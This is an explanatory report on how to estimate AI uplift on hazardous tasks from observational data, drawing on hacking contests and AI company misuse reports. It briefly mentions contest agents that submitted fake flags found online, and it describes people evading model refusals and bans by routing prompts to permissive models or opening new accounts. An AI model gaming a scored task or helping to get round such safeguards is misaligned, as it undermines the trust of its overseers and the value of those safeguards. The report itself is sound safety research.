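# Estimating how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks by comparing users and non-users

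## What is AI uplift, and why estimate it from users' own choices?

AI uplift is how much AI assistance changes a person's chance of succeeding at a task, compared with the same person working without AI but with every other tool they have, such as a search engine, textbooks and colleagues. Uplift can be zero or negative. Researchers in AI safety care most about uplift on hazardous tasks, where success could enable serious harm. Examples include breaking into a company's network, running a fraud and completing a step in making a pathogen. Researchers usually measure uplift on proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for hazardous ones.

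Researchers can estimate uplift in two broad ways. They can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, as the research organization Active Site did in a laboratory trial. Or they can let people choose whether to use AI, record their choices and how well they did, and compare the users with similar non-users. Such records, called observational data, are often cheap and plentiful, but people who choose AI may differ from people who don't in ways that affect their success, and this causes most of the difficulty.

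### Two results per person, one of them never seen

Statisticians define the effect of a cause through potential outcomes, an idea that Jerzy Neyman developed in the 1920s and Donald Rubin later extended. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result they would get with AI, and Y(0), the result they would get without it. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the effect of AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). This is 1 for someone who would succeed only with AI, 0 for someone whose result would be the same either way, and −1 for someone who would succeed only without AI. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for one person on one attempt, so they work with averages over groups.

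The choice of group matters. Write D = 1 for users and D = 0 for non-users, and let E stand for an average, with the group named after the bar. The effect on users is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1],

while the average effect on everyone is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], which also counts what AI would have done for people who never touched it.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Of 5,000 people who attempt a proxy task, 1,000 choose to use AI.

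| | Users (1,000) | Non-users (4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with AI | 30% (seen) | 12% (never seen) |
| Success rate without AI | 20% (never seen) | 8% (seen) |
| Effect of AI | 10 points | 4 points |

AI lifts experienced people from 24% to 36% and novices only from 4% to 6%. Experienced people make up 80% of users and 20% of non-users. The average effect on users is therefore 10 percentage points. The average effect on everyone is 5.2 points, because four in five people are non-users, who would have gained less.

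Having access to AI is also different from using it. Suppose a company opens a model to 1,000 people, 400 of them use it on the task, and it raises their success rate by 10 percentage points. That 10-point gain is the effect of use, while the effect of access, averaged over all 1,000 people, is 4 points. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, define uplift as the effect of "access to or use of" AI systems, which covers both. A developer deciding whether to release a model controls access, but a comparison of users with non-users concerns the effect of use, since most non-users today could open a chatbot if they wanted to.

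The notation relies on two further assumptions that may not hold. The first is that "using AI" means roughly the same thing for everyone, but one user may type a single question while another leaves a group of AI agents running overnight. The second is that one person's choice does not affect another person's result, but a team that gets an answer from AI may pass it on to a team that used none.

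### Ratios and differences when success is rare

Two common ways to report the size of an effect can leave opposite impressions on hazardous tasks. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI and four in 1,000 succeed with it. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 4, so AI quadruples the chance of success. But the difference between the rates is 0.3 percentage points, which sounds negligible. On an easier proxy task, AI might raise success from 40% to 60%, which is a difference of 20 points but a risk ratio of only 1.5.

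Neither number alone is enough to judge how worried to be. Estimating harm requires the difference in success rates, the number of attempts and the damage each success would do. Three extra successes per 1,000 attempts is a lot if thousands of people try and each success could kill many. If only a dozen people ever try, the expected number of extra successes is about 0.04.

Rarity is also much of the reason researchers use proxy tasks. In a trial of the imagined hazardous task with 55 people in each group, the chance that nobody in either group succeeds is roughly three in four, and in that case the researchers would learn almost nothing. Proxy tasks have success rates high enough to study, but researchers then have to extrapolate the result to the rare event. Applying the proxy task's ratio of 1.5 to a base rate of one in 1,000 gives 1.5 in 1,000, while applying its 20-point difference gives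 about one in five. The proxy data alone do not justify either calculation. Where nobody could succeed without AI, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

### Why safety decisions need a counterfactual

Suppose investigators find that half of the people convicted of some type of fraud had used a chatbot to prepare it. Some of those users, perhaps nearly all, would have managed with a search engine and a template, so the chatbot caused fewer than half of the frauds. A developer considering a restriction wants to know how many harms it would prevent, since it would also inconvenience people with legitimate uses. That number depends on what the offenders would have done without the chatbot.

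Developers have written this comparison into their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for risks that meet five criteria. One is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that people without access to frontier AI cannot currently bring about the outcome with existing tools. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its middle tier at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For cyberattacks, the corresponding tier is "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

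Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, keeps the idea of uplift in its main weapons thresholds but doesn't use the word. One threshold covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. Another, for novel weapons, covers work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These thresholds change often. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for capabilities that could "substantially uplift" state weapons programs with moderate resources, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold that May. In *Pacing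 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI also promised to develop its Preparedness Framework further.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code through which developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to "conducting model evaluations" for each systemic risk they identify. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "human uplift studies" among the methods, along with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Code sets no threshold like OpenAI's or Anthropic's in its commitments on risk analysis, and signatories define their own risk tiers.

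Two details in this wording limit what a comparison of users and non-users can contribute. The first is the baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Anthropic uses the AI of 2023 for novel weapons, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers to a "status quo". Non-users in current data have today's tools, including search engines that may return AI-written answers. If those tools have become more helpful since 2021, the comparison will understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

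The other is whose success counts. Both companies' thresholds for known weapons concern people with only basic technical training. In the invented example, the effect on users is 10 points, but this comes mostly from experienced people, and the effect on novices is only 2 points. So an accurate estimate of the effect on users could still be a poor guide to whether a model has crossed a threshold. The highest cyber thresholds give people almost no role. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that can, among other things, find and develop serious new exploits "without human intervention", and the company reported in August 2026 that its then-upcoming model Astra might meet it. For these thresholds, tests of the model acting alone are the natural evidence, and comparisons between people matter less.

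### What the raw gap contains

The simplest observational estimate is the raw gap, the users' success rate minus the non-users'. In the example it is 30% − 8% = 22 points, more than twice the true effect on users. A short piece of algebra shows where the excess comes from. The result seen for users is Y(1) and the result seen for non-users is Y(0), so the raw gap is E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]. Subtract and then add back what users would have achieved without AI, and the gap splits in two:

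E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] )

The raw gap equals the effect on users plus the gap that would have existed without AI, which here is 22 = 10 + 12. The 12 points are selection bias, because the users were already better at the task. A confounder is a trait that affects both whether someone uses AI and whether they succeed, such as experience in this example. In real data, possible confounders include skill, motivation, free time and money for a better subscription.

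The bias can also make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose the people who turn to AI are the ones who are stuck. They would succeed 4% of the time alone and 8% with AI, while non-users succeed 8% of the time. The raw gap is zero even though AI has doubled the users' success rate. For a safety decision, underestimating uplift is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes the AI seem safer than it is.

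### The two conditions for a fair comparison

Adjusted comparisons try to remove the second term by comparing users with similar non-users. In the example, a researcher who had recorded everyone's experience could compare experienced users with experienced non-users (36% against 24%) and novice users with novice non-users (6% against 4%). The differences are 12 and 2 percentage points. Since 80% of users are experienced and 20% are novices, the weighted average is 10 points, the correct effect on users. Comparing people this way is harder when there are many traits, so researchers often use the propensity score, the probability that a person with given recorded traits uses AI.

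This works under two conditions. The more demanding one is unconfoundedness, the assumption that users and non-users with the same recorded traits would have done equally well under the same conditions. For the effect on users, only performance without AI has to match:

E[Y(0) | D = 1, X = x] = E[Y(0) | D = 0, X = x]

Here X stands for the recorded traits and x for any combination of them found among users. To estimate the average effect on everyone, the researcher also needs the same equality to hold for Y(1), because they must work out how non-users would have done with AI.

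No analysis of the data can confirm that equation, because its left side is the success rate that users would have had without AI, the cell of the table marked "never seen". Suppose the researcher had not recorded experience and knew only that users succeeded 30% of the time and non-users 8%. If users would have succeeded 20% of the time without AI, the effect is 10 points. If they would have succeeded 8% of the time, the effect is 22 points, and if 30%, AI had no effect. All three possibilities produce the same records, so even a much larger sample would only estimate the 30% and the 8% more precisely, without showing which possibility is true. The case for unconfoundedness has to come from outside the data, from knowing why people chose AI and whether the records include those reasons. Random assignment avoids the problem by making the choice independent of the person, so that the two groups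 would perform alike without AI, apart from chance.

The other condition, overlap, requires people of every recorded type to appear among both users and non-users. To estimate the effect on users alone, researchers only need non-users of every type found among users. They can check this condition, at least roughly, by looking for types that appear in only one group. If every professional team in a contest uses AI, for example, there are no professional non-users to compare them with. The researcher must then either drop the professionals and estimate the effect for amateurs only, or use other people's results to guess how the professionals would have done without AI.

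Overlap becomes harder to find as AI use spreads. Unconfoundedness also becomes less plausible, because the few people who still work without AI may be unusual in unrecorded ways. For example, they may be highly skilled purists or people who are barely trying.

### The appeal of observational data

One reason to use people's own choices, despite these problems, is that they reflect real motivation. Organizers of a trial cannot recruit actual criminals or terrorists, so they pay students or professionals to attempt a task, and those participants may give up sooner than someone who badly wants the result. A contestant who wants to win, or an offender who wants the money, has chosen both the goal and how to use AI to reach it. Observational data on such people is therefore attractive for estimating what AI does in practice, even though their motivation is also a likely confounder.

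Scale is another advantage. Contest platforms, AI companies and police forces already collect records in their ordinary work, so adding another thousand people to an analysis can cost very little. Large samples help most when success is rare, as in the one-in-1,000 example, but they reduce only the noise in an estimate, not its bias.

A trial also takes months to design, recruit for and run, so the model it tested may be out of date by the time its results appear. Records of what people did last month involve the models they had then, but those records often mix several models without showing which one a person used.

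Finally, estimating uplift from users' own choices doesn't require assigning anyone to a dangerous task. An experimenter cannot ethically tell half of a group to attempt a fraud with AI and the other half to attempt it without, but frauds happen anyway and leave records. The European Code already has companies collecting some of these records. Its signatories commit to monitoring their models after release, and it suggests "reviewing and analysing historical incident data" as one way to gather background information. But incident records alone are not enough to estimate uplift, because they cover people who succeeded or got caught, and seldom include comparable people who tried without AI or people who failed unnoticed.

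Few researchers have estimated uplift from users' own choices so far. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people running them, and 15 were randomized trials. Observational evidence is scarcer, and most of it comes from proxy tasks, where everyone attempts the same thing and the results are scored. Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which teams break into prepared targets to find hidden strings of text, are a good example.

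## What do hacking competitions show about teams with and without AI?

The largest comparison so far may be from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest run by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box in November 2025. Some teams entered AI agents, which are AI models set up to use tools and work through many steps with little supervision, while other teams were human-only. Both groups attempted the same 36 challenges across nine areas of security and four levels of difficulty. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (March 2026) compares 120 AI-agent teams with 958 human-only teams, leaving out teams that registered but never attempted a challenge.

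### The NeuroGrid results

On average across the challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. Of the 120 AI teams, 87 (72.5%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams (46%). Hack The Box reports the AI share as 73.3%, although the counts give 72.5%.

Hack The Box also gives solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, an improvement of about 70%. On the report's cover, the company applies this figure to teams "with one challenge completed", which presumably means at least one. But in its press release, it describes the 16% as the rate for "top human-only teams". The cover's description is more likely to be correct, because the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the top teams probably averaged far more than 16%.

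If the cover is right, we can calculate average solve rates for all the teams that tried, including those that solved nothing. About 72.5% of AI teams solved at least one challenge, and those teams solved 27% of the challenges on average, so the average across all 120 AI teams was about 20%. The same calculation gives about 7% for human-only teams, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 2.7.

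Much of this gap comes from teams that solved nothing. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge never finished one, although the contest included challenges rated "Very Easy". Some of those teams lacked the skill, but others may have looked at one challenge and left. Teams that made the effort to set up an AI agent were probably more committed from the start.

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a "controlled comparison". Both groups faced the same challenges over the same period, but teams chose for themselves which version of the contest to enter, and some of the AI entrants were specialists. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe how the winning agent, built by their company, Alias Robotics, captured 41 of the 45 flags (some challenges had several). They had already entered it in four other contests that year. The fifth-placed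 entrant, 0ca (2025, *Neurogrid CTF*), also brought a home-built hacking agent and captured 38 flags. Giving an ordinary human-only team a chatbot would not have made it a team like these.

It's also unclear how much the AI teams' results reflect people getting help from AI. Hack The Box describes the teams as "AI-augmented", with humans in the loop. But 0ca reports solving no challenge by hand and playing a "purely supervisory" role, launching the agents and prompting them to try something else when they stopped without a solution. 0ca did work more interactively with the AI on one stretch of five challenges. Either way, the human-only teams' scores are a poor guess at what 0ca would have achieved without the agents. Statisticians can calculate how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain the whole gap, but they can't tell from the contest records how strong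 it was.

Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells cybersecurity training to companies, and its report recommends that companies train their staff to direct AI agents. This doesn't make the counts suspect, but it is a reason to consider them separately from the company's interpretation.

### What an average of ratios measures

The 3.2 is higher than the 2.7 because Hack The Box averaged ratios across the challenges. For each challenge, the company divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did. Hack The Box says this method keeps the challenges that most teams attempted from dominating the result.

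An invented contest with two challenges shows what this does:

| | AI teams | Human-only teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy challenge | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Hard challenge | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Average | 33% | 20.5% | 3.75 |

The average of the two ratios is 3.75. But AI teams solved 33% of the challenges on average and human-only teams solved 20.5%, so AI teams solved 1.6 times as many. The average of ratios gives the hard challenge as much weight as the easy one, even though few teams of either type solved it. The real data have a similar but smaller discrepancy. On Very Easy challenges, the average solve rates were 42.6% for AI teams and 19.1% for human-only teams, a ratio of 2.2, while the company's average of ratios is 2.4.

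Ratios for hard challenges also depend on very few teams. If 7 of the 120 AI teams and 10 of the 958 human-only teams solve a challenge, the ratio is 5.6. If five more human-only teams solve it, the ratio falls to 3.7. The figure of 3.2 fairly describes the AI teams' relative advantage on a typical challenge. It does not mean that AI teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges, much less that AI tripled anyone's ability.

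### Why final rank cannot stand in for skill

Hack The Box then repeated the comparison for higher-ranked teams only, and the ratio fell. The team counts below assume that the company selected the top teams from each group separately.

| Teams compared | AI teams | Human-only teams | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 958 | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 30 | about 240 | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 12 | about 96 | 2.3 |
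| Top 5% | 6 | about 48 | 1.69 |

Hack The Box treats this as a finding about experience. Its summary for business leaders, *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, says AI helps lower-ranked teams solve "meaningfully more challenges", while elite teams already have most of the ability they need. The company's report labels the 3.2 "early career", the 2.84 "mid career" and the 1.69 "elite". But the groups are based on final ranking, not career stage, and the "early career" group is the whole field, including the elite teams.

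Final rank is a post-treatment variable, meaning that AI use may have changed it. If a mediocre team finishes in the top 5% because it has an excellent agent, comparing it with the top 5% of human-only teams means comparing mediocre hackers with some of the best in the contest.

This would be a problem even if the two groups had started out identical. Imagine 100 teams with AI and 100 without, each group with 10 expert teams and 90 novice teams. Without AI, an expert team solves 20 challenges and a novice team solves 2. Suppose AI doesn't help the experts, but 20 of the novice teams have a very good agent and solve 24 challenges each, while the other 70 still solve 2. The teams with AI then average 8.2 challenges and the teams without it average 3.8, a ratio of 2.2. The top 10% of teams with AI are all novices with good agents, who solve 24 each, while the top 10% of teams without AI are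 the experts, who solve 20 each. The ratio among the "elite" is therefore 1.2.

AI doesn't help the experts at all, and the elite AI group contains none of them. Someone reading these ratios as Hack The Box does would still conclude that AI helps experts a little. A randomized trial would produce the same misleading pattern if its analysts grouped people by their final scores.

The 27% and 16% apparently count only teams that solved something, which causes a similar problem. Suppose there are again 100 similar teams in each group. Without AI, 46 teams solve something, averaging 6 challenges each. With AI, the 46 matching teams average 9, and another 26 that would otherwise have solved nothing solve 2 each. The average among teams with AI that solved something is then about 6.5, barely above 6, even though AI raised the stronger teams' scores by half. Leaving out teams that solved nothing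 hides most of AI's effect here because AI brought weak teams into the average, but with other numbers it could exaggerate the effect.

Hack The Box's speed figures have this problem too, because they cover only the teams that solved each challenge. The company reports that AI teams were 43% faster among all solving teams and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* instead says AI teams were "marginally slower on average" across all solving teams. Even if the two accounts agreed, the median time could mislead, because AI could make every team faster and still raise the median by letting slow teams finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned.

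The 1.69 ratio should be treated with caution for two more reasons. First, it is based on about six AI teams, so one team solving or missing a challenge changes the AI solve rate on that challenge by about 17 percentage points. Second, a solve rate cannot exceed 100%. If the top human-only teams solve half of the challenges, the AI teams' overall rate can be at most double theirs, however good the AI is. The best human-only team solved every challenge, so help from AI could not have raised its score. Some of the fall in the ratio may therefore come from teams running out of challenges to solve.

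Grouping the results by challenge difficulty avoids selecting on outcomes, provided the organizers set the ratings before anyone competed. Hack The Box found that the average ratio rose from 2.4 on Very Easy challenges to 3.89 on Medium ones, then fell to 2.97 on Hard ones. The AI teams failed to solve three challenges. These figures show where the AI teams had the greatest advantage, though the two groups may still have differed in skill and effort. To learn how uplift varies with skill, researchers would need to measure skill before the contest, for example from each team's results in earlier contests.

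### Do strong teams adopt AI, or does AI make teams strong?

In May 2026, Hack The Box ran the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a five-day contest for corporate teams, some of which registered accounts for AI agents alongside their human members. According to the company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams had a total of 93 agent accounts, which made up 2.7% of all registered accounts. Yet 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had at least one agent account.

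One explanation is that AI made those teams strong. An agent can work through the night and attempt several challenges at once, which might lift a team from 60th place into the top 25. The other explanation is that strong teams adopted agents first. They tend to have larger budgets, more practice and members who enjoy building tools, and they might have finished in the same places without AI. Both explanations could be true, and the final ranking would look the same in either case.

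Help Net Security's later report, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, favors the explanation that stronger teams were more likely to adopt AI, stating that "the people who least needed help were the ones who brought it." That may be right, but knowing who needed help requires knowing how the teams would have done without AI. Hack The Box is more careful here than it was about NeuroGrid. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) quotes the company saying that the findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better."

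Team size alone could produce some of the pattern. The event allows teams of 1 to 30 players, according to its Hack The Box page. If each account had the same 2.7% chance of being an agent account, regardless of how good the team was, a team with 3 accounts would include an agent about 8% of the time, and a team with 30 accounts about 56% of the time. Larger teams can also cover more challenges, so they would tend to finish higher whether or not their agents did anything useful. Comparing teams of the same size would remove this part of the association.

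The agents' own scores do not show how much AI helped their teams. Agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points, both more than their 2.7% share of accounts. But these accounts were concentrated on strong teams, whose human members probably also scored above average. A person can also submit a flag that an agent found, or use an agent's partial answer to finish a challenge, and would then get the credit in the records.

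The event's rules let every team use AI as a "co-pilot" for tasks such as summarizing code and writing scripts, but fully autonomous solving was outside the event's scope. The data therefore compare teams that registered an agent with teams that may have used AI in other ways. If agents help, but the teams without them got much of the same help from chatbots, the comparison will understate the effect of AI as a whole.

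A smaller study offers some evidence that hacking skill and skilled AI use go together. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest and gave them all an AI assistant. The highest scorers generally reported high expertise in both hacking and AI. If this holds in other contests, hacking skill is a confounder, and comparisons that ignore it will tend to overstate uplift.

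However, Tang and colleagues found that AI expertise might make up for some missing hacking knowledge. Among participants with little hacking expertise but high AI expertise, 64% achieved intermediate to high scores. Among those with little expertise in either, 85% completed at most one challenge. But the researchers measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges that participants said they had solved with AI, which weakens the evidence of uplift. Participants who had solved many challenges this way had also practiced hacking, so their own skill may explain their scores.

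### Comparing contestants with earlier ones

Researchers can also compare all contestants' results from before and after AI became widespread, regardless of who used it. In Hack The Box's corporate contests, two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the 2024 contest and 13.8 hours into the 2026 one. The company names AI as a leading cause but acknowledges that the challenges, the competitors and their other tools also changed.

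picoCTF, an annual online contest that Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab institute runs mainly for students, provides a longer record. It drew 14,286 participants in 2026. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of six years of picoCTF data, reports that the overall solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% in earlier years to above 18% in 2026. Teams ranked 6th to 50th solved between 71% and 92% of the hard challenges each year from 2021 to 2025, and all of them in 2026.

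First-time entrants also did better. Between 20% and 26% of active newcomers solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and nearly half did in 2026. The share who solved three or more rose from 6% in 2021 to nearly a quarter in 2026. Among American middle and high school teams, the share that solved at least one hard challenge rose from about one in five in 2025 to half in 2026.

Unlike NeuroGrid, a before-and-after comparison like this isn't skewed by the keenest or most skilled people choosing AI, because each year's figures include both users and non-users. It also closely resembles OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats, because contestants in 2021 had only that year's tools.

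What it loses is any direct view of AI's effect on the people who used it. CyLab did not record AI use, so the change in success mixes three unknowns:

change in success rate = (share who used AI × effect on users) + effect of everything else that changed

This version of the formula assumes that nobody used AI in the earlier year. For example, if the rate rose from 6% to 18%, everyone used AI in 2026 and nothing else changed, the average effect on users was 12 percentage points. If only half used it, the effect was 24 points. If half used it and better teaching accounted for 4 of the 12 points, the effect was 16 points. Many people already had AI in 2025, so a comparison of 2026 with 2025 mainly reflects better models and wider use.

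Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause of the rise, and they argue against three other explanations. For example, they judge that the challenges did not get easier. They also doubt that leaked answers explain the rise, because leaks usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, and in 2026 the speedup began as soon as the contest opened. These two arguments are reasonable, though the first relies on the organizers' own view of how hard their challenges were.

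The authors argue less convincingly against the last alternative, an influx of stronger contestants. They reason that a more talented field would have improved uniformly, whereas newcomers did better and returning users slipped. But returning users were measured by their rank relative to everyone else, so talented newcomers would have caused them to slip.

That measure also makes the report's most striking result harder to interpret. Among people who returned for a second contest before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their score percentile. Among those whose second contest came after 2023, only 41% did. AI may have stopped people from learning, which Kearns and colleagues treat as a serious possibility. But because a percentile is relative to the field, a returning contestant could solve many more challenges than before and still drop in percentile if the rest of the field had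 improved even more.

The two groups of returning users also differ in size, with 800 people in the earlier group and 3,824 in the later one. Everyone in the earlier group moved from the 2021 contest to the 2022 one, so the 84% comes from a single pair of years. The 2022 contest was also unusual, and Kearns and colleagues exclude it when they describe newcomers because an expanded beginner track had raised the results. They think the later group was very probably broader and less specialized. However, they report that returning users improved less on hard challenges too, so rank alone may not explain the fall.

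The contest also got shorter, from 14 days through 2024 to 10 days in 2025 and 2026. This gave people less time to solve hard challenges, so it probably made the rise in solve rates smaller than it would otherwise have been. It can't explain the jump between 2025 and 2026, because both contests lasted 10 days.

Changes in who enters are harder to deal with. The authors call newcomers' results a "clean signal" because newcomers have not yet learned anything from the platform. But CyLab has kept its library of practice challenges open all year since late 2020, so someone entering a first contest in 2026 could have practiced there for months. An experienced contestant could also open a new account and count as a newcomer.

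Still, the change was so large and sudden that AI very likely played some part, and there is some direct evidence that contestants used it. In 2026 the platform logged automated scanning and wrong answers arriving faster than a person could type them. Some contestants who appealed their disqualification told the organizers that their agents had found fake flags online and submitted them. This evidence shows that some people used agents, but not how many did or how much it improved their results.

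The same approach can work with a single person. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, gave a hacking agent to a computer science student who had never entered a hacking contest and had her attempt five challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. She solved four. For comparison, they surveyed 29 people who had tried the original challenges, though only four to 18 of them answered for each challenge. The student was slower than the survey average on three of the five, including one she spent seven hours on, compared with an average of 1.8.

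The student was new to hacking but had about six years of experience in IT work. In the comparison group, about half of the respondents said they used AI for individual tasks such as coding. The student never attempted similar challenges without the agent, so nobody knows how many of the four she would have solved anyway.

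## What can company logs and crime records show?

The organizers of picoCTF knew how every team scored but not who used AI. AI companies can see how people used AI, because their logs contain prompts, answers and account details such as the sign-up date. But the logs have no data on non-users, rarely include the final result, and reveal little about what a person can do offline.

### What AI companies' logs leave out

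Everyone in a company's logs is a user, so the logs have no comparison group of people working without AI. The nearest substitute may be people whose requests the company refused, because they wanted help and didn't get it. However, many of them can get it elsewhere. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time without AI and 20% with it, and 60% of the people one company refuses turn to an equally good rival. The refused group then succeeds 16% of the time, so the gap between them and the people the company helped is 4 percentage points, although the true effect is 10.

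People switch models to get around refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a platform for life-science researchers whose developer sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. A researcher whose prompts were sent there would appear in Anthropic's logs to have received no help.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of users. In the report, more than a dozen unrelated customers used one reseller's account. After Anthropic banned another operator's accounts, the operator regained access within days and was soon using accounts under new identities, so one person could look like several new users. Some people don't know which model they are using. Over ten days, the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's.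 Those customers could mistakenly say in a survey that they had never used Claude.

Bans remove people from the logs too. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that 1.45 million accounts were banned in the second half of 2025 for violations of all kinds. A banned user's project can look abandoned when the user has moved to another system. If the company is most likely to ban people who are making clear progress on harmful projects, such projects will also look rarer and less advanced in the remaining logs than they are.

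Prompts give some clues about a user's skill, but an expert who gives a chatbot routine work can look like a beginner. Prompts are also post-treatment variables, because someone who has spent a month learning from a chatbot will probably ask more expert questions. Comparing people whose prompts look equally expert could therefore hide part of what AI taught them.

Logs usually don't show the final result because they stop when the person leaves. In one of the September cases, a group developing guided rockets came back to Claude within hours of a failed test to find out why it had failed. If the test had succeeded, they would have had less reason to mention it. The results in the logs may therefore overrepresent failures.

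A company can have a model judge from the transcript whether each conversation succeeded, instead of waiting for real results. But a novice may accept a wrong answer and leave satisfied, while an expert notices the mistake and objects. The model would then count the same answer as a success for the novice and a failure for the expert.

### Comparing long-standing and new users

Anthropic (2026) used transcript judgments in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sampled conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, according to Claude's assessment. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also adjusted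 for the model, type of use and country.

People may get better at using Claude with practice, the explanation Anthropic finds intriguing. But the company acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

If less successful users quit more often, that alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, so the average is 70%. Within six months, three-quarters of the weaker group and one-quarter of the stronger group quit, and nobody improves. Three in four of the remaining users are from the stronger group, so the average success rate is 75%.

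Anthropic's adjustments rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that long-standing users just bring different kinds of tasks. But they don't account for differences in skill between people doing the same task, so the adjusted gap could overstate what people gain from practice. It could also understate the gain, because practice may teach people which tasks Claude handles well and which model to choose, and a comparison within the same task and model leaves out that benefit.

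Even a perfect estimate of that gain would not measure uplift. Suppose long-standing users succeed 75% of the time with Claude and would succeed 70% of the time without AI, while new users succeed 70% of the time with Claude and would succeed 50% of the time without AI. The long-standing users do better, but AI raises their success rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for the new users. Of these four rates, the logs contain only the two with Claude.

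### Five cases of biology research

The September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that Anthropic thought could support biological weapons development. In one, the company's filters blocked a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third person used Claude to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical goals. All five were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

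The logs cannot show what these scientists would have achieved without AI, but some details help. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited and "primarily clerical", partly because its filters had confined the researcher to its weakest class of models. Those models cannot do expert-level biology research, so they could hardly have supplied expertise the researcher lacked. This argument puts a rough upper limit on uplift without a comparison group, but AI may still have sped up the project, and the argument weakens as models improve.

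The person with the one-hour grant application used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design. But the application described access to high-containment laboratories, and scientists with such access could presumably write the application without AI if they had more time. AI may have saved the applicant weeks without changing the chance of winning the grant or completing the research. If uplift is defined as a change in the chance of success, it could then be close to zero, at least until the applicant spends the saved weeks on another project.

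The blocked application also raises the question of what "without AI" would mean for these researchers. The virus research appears to have continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results. Meanwhile, the platform's developer set the platform up to send biology prompts to more permissive models. If those models were just as useful, Claude made little difference, even if AI as a whole made a large one. A developer considering a restriction on its own model needs to know how much difference that model makes, while a government considering rules for every developer is more interested in the effect of AI as a whole.

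The five cases also can't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search gives a better idea of what is typical, but it doesn't cover scientists at the same institutions who worked without Claude. Anthropic treats the cases only as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern routinely get around its access controls, not as evidence of imminent biological threats.

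The company makes stronger claims about hacking. It writes that several operators attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. It may well be right, but it did not compare these operators with similar ones working without AI. Some of the operators were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large data thefts, so they may have had considerable skill of their own.

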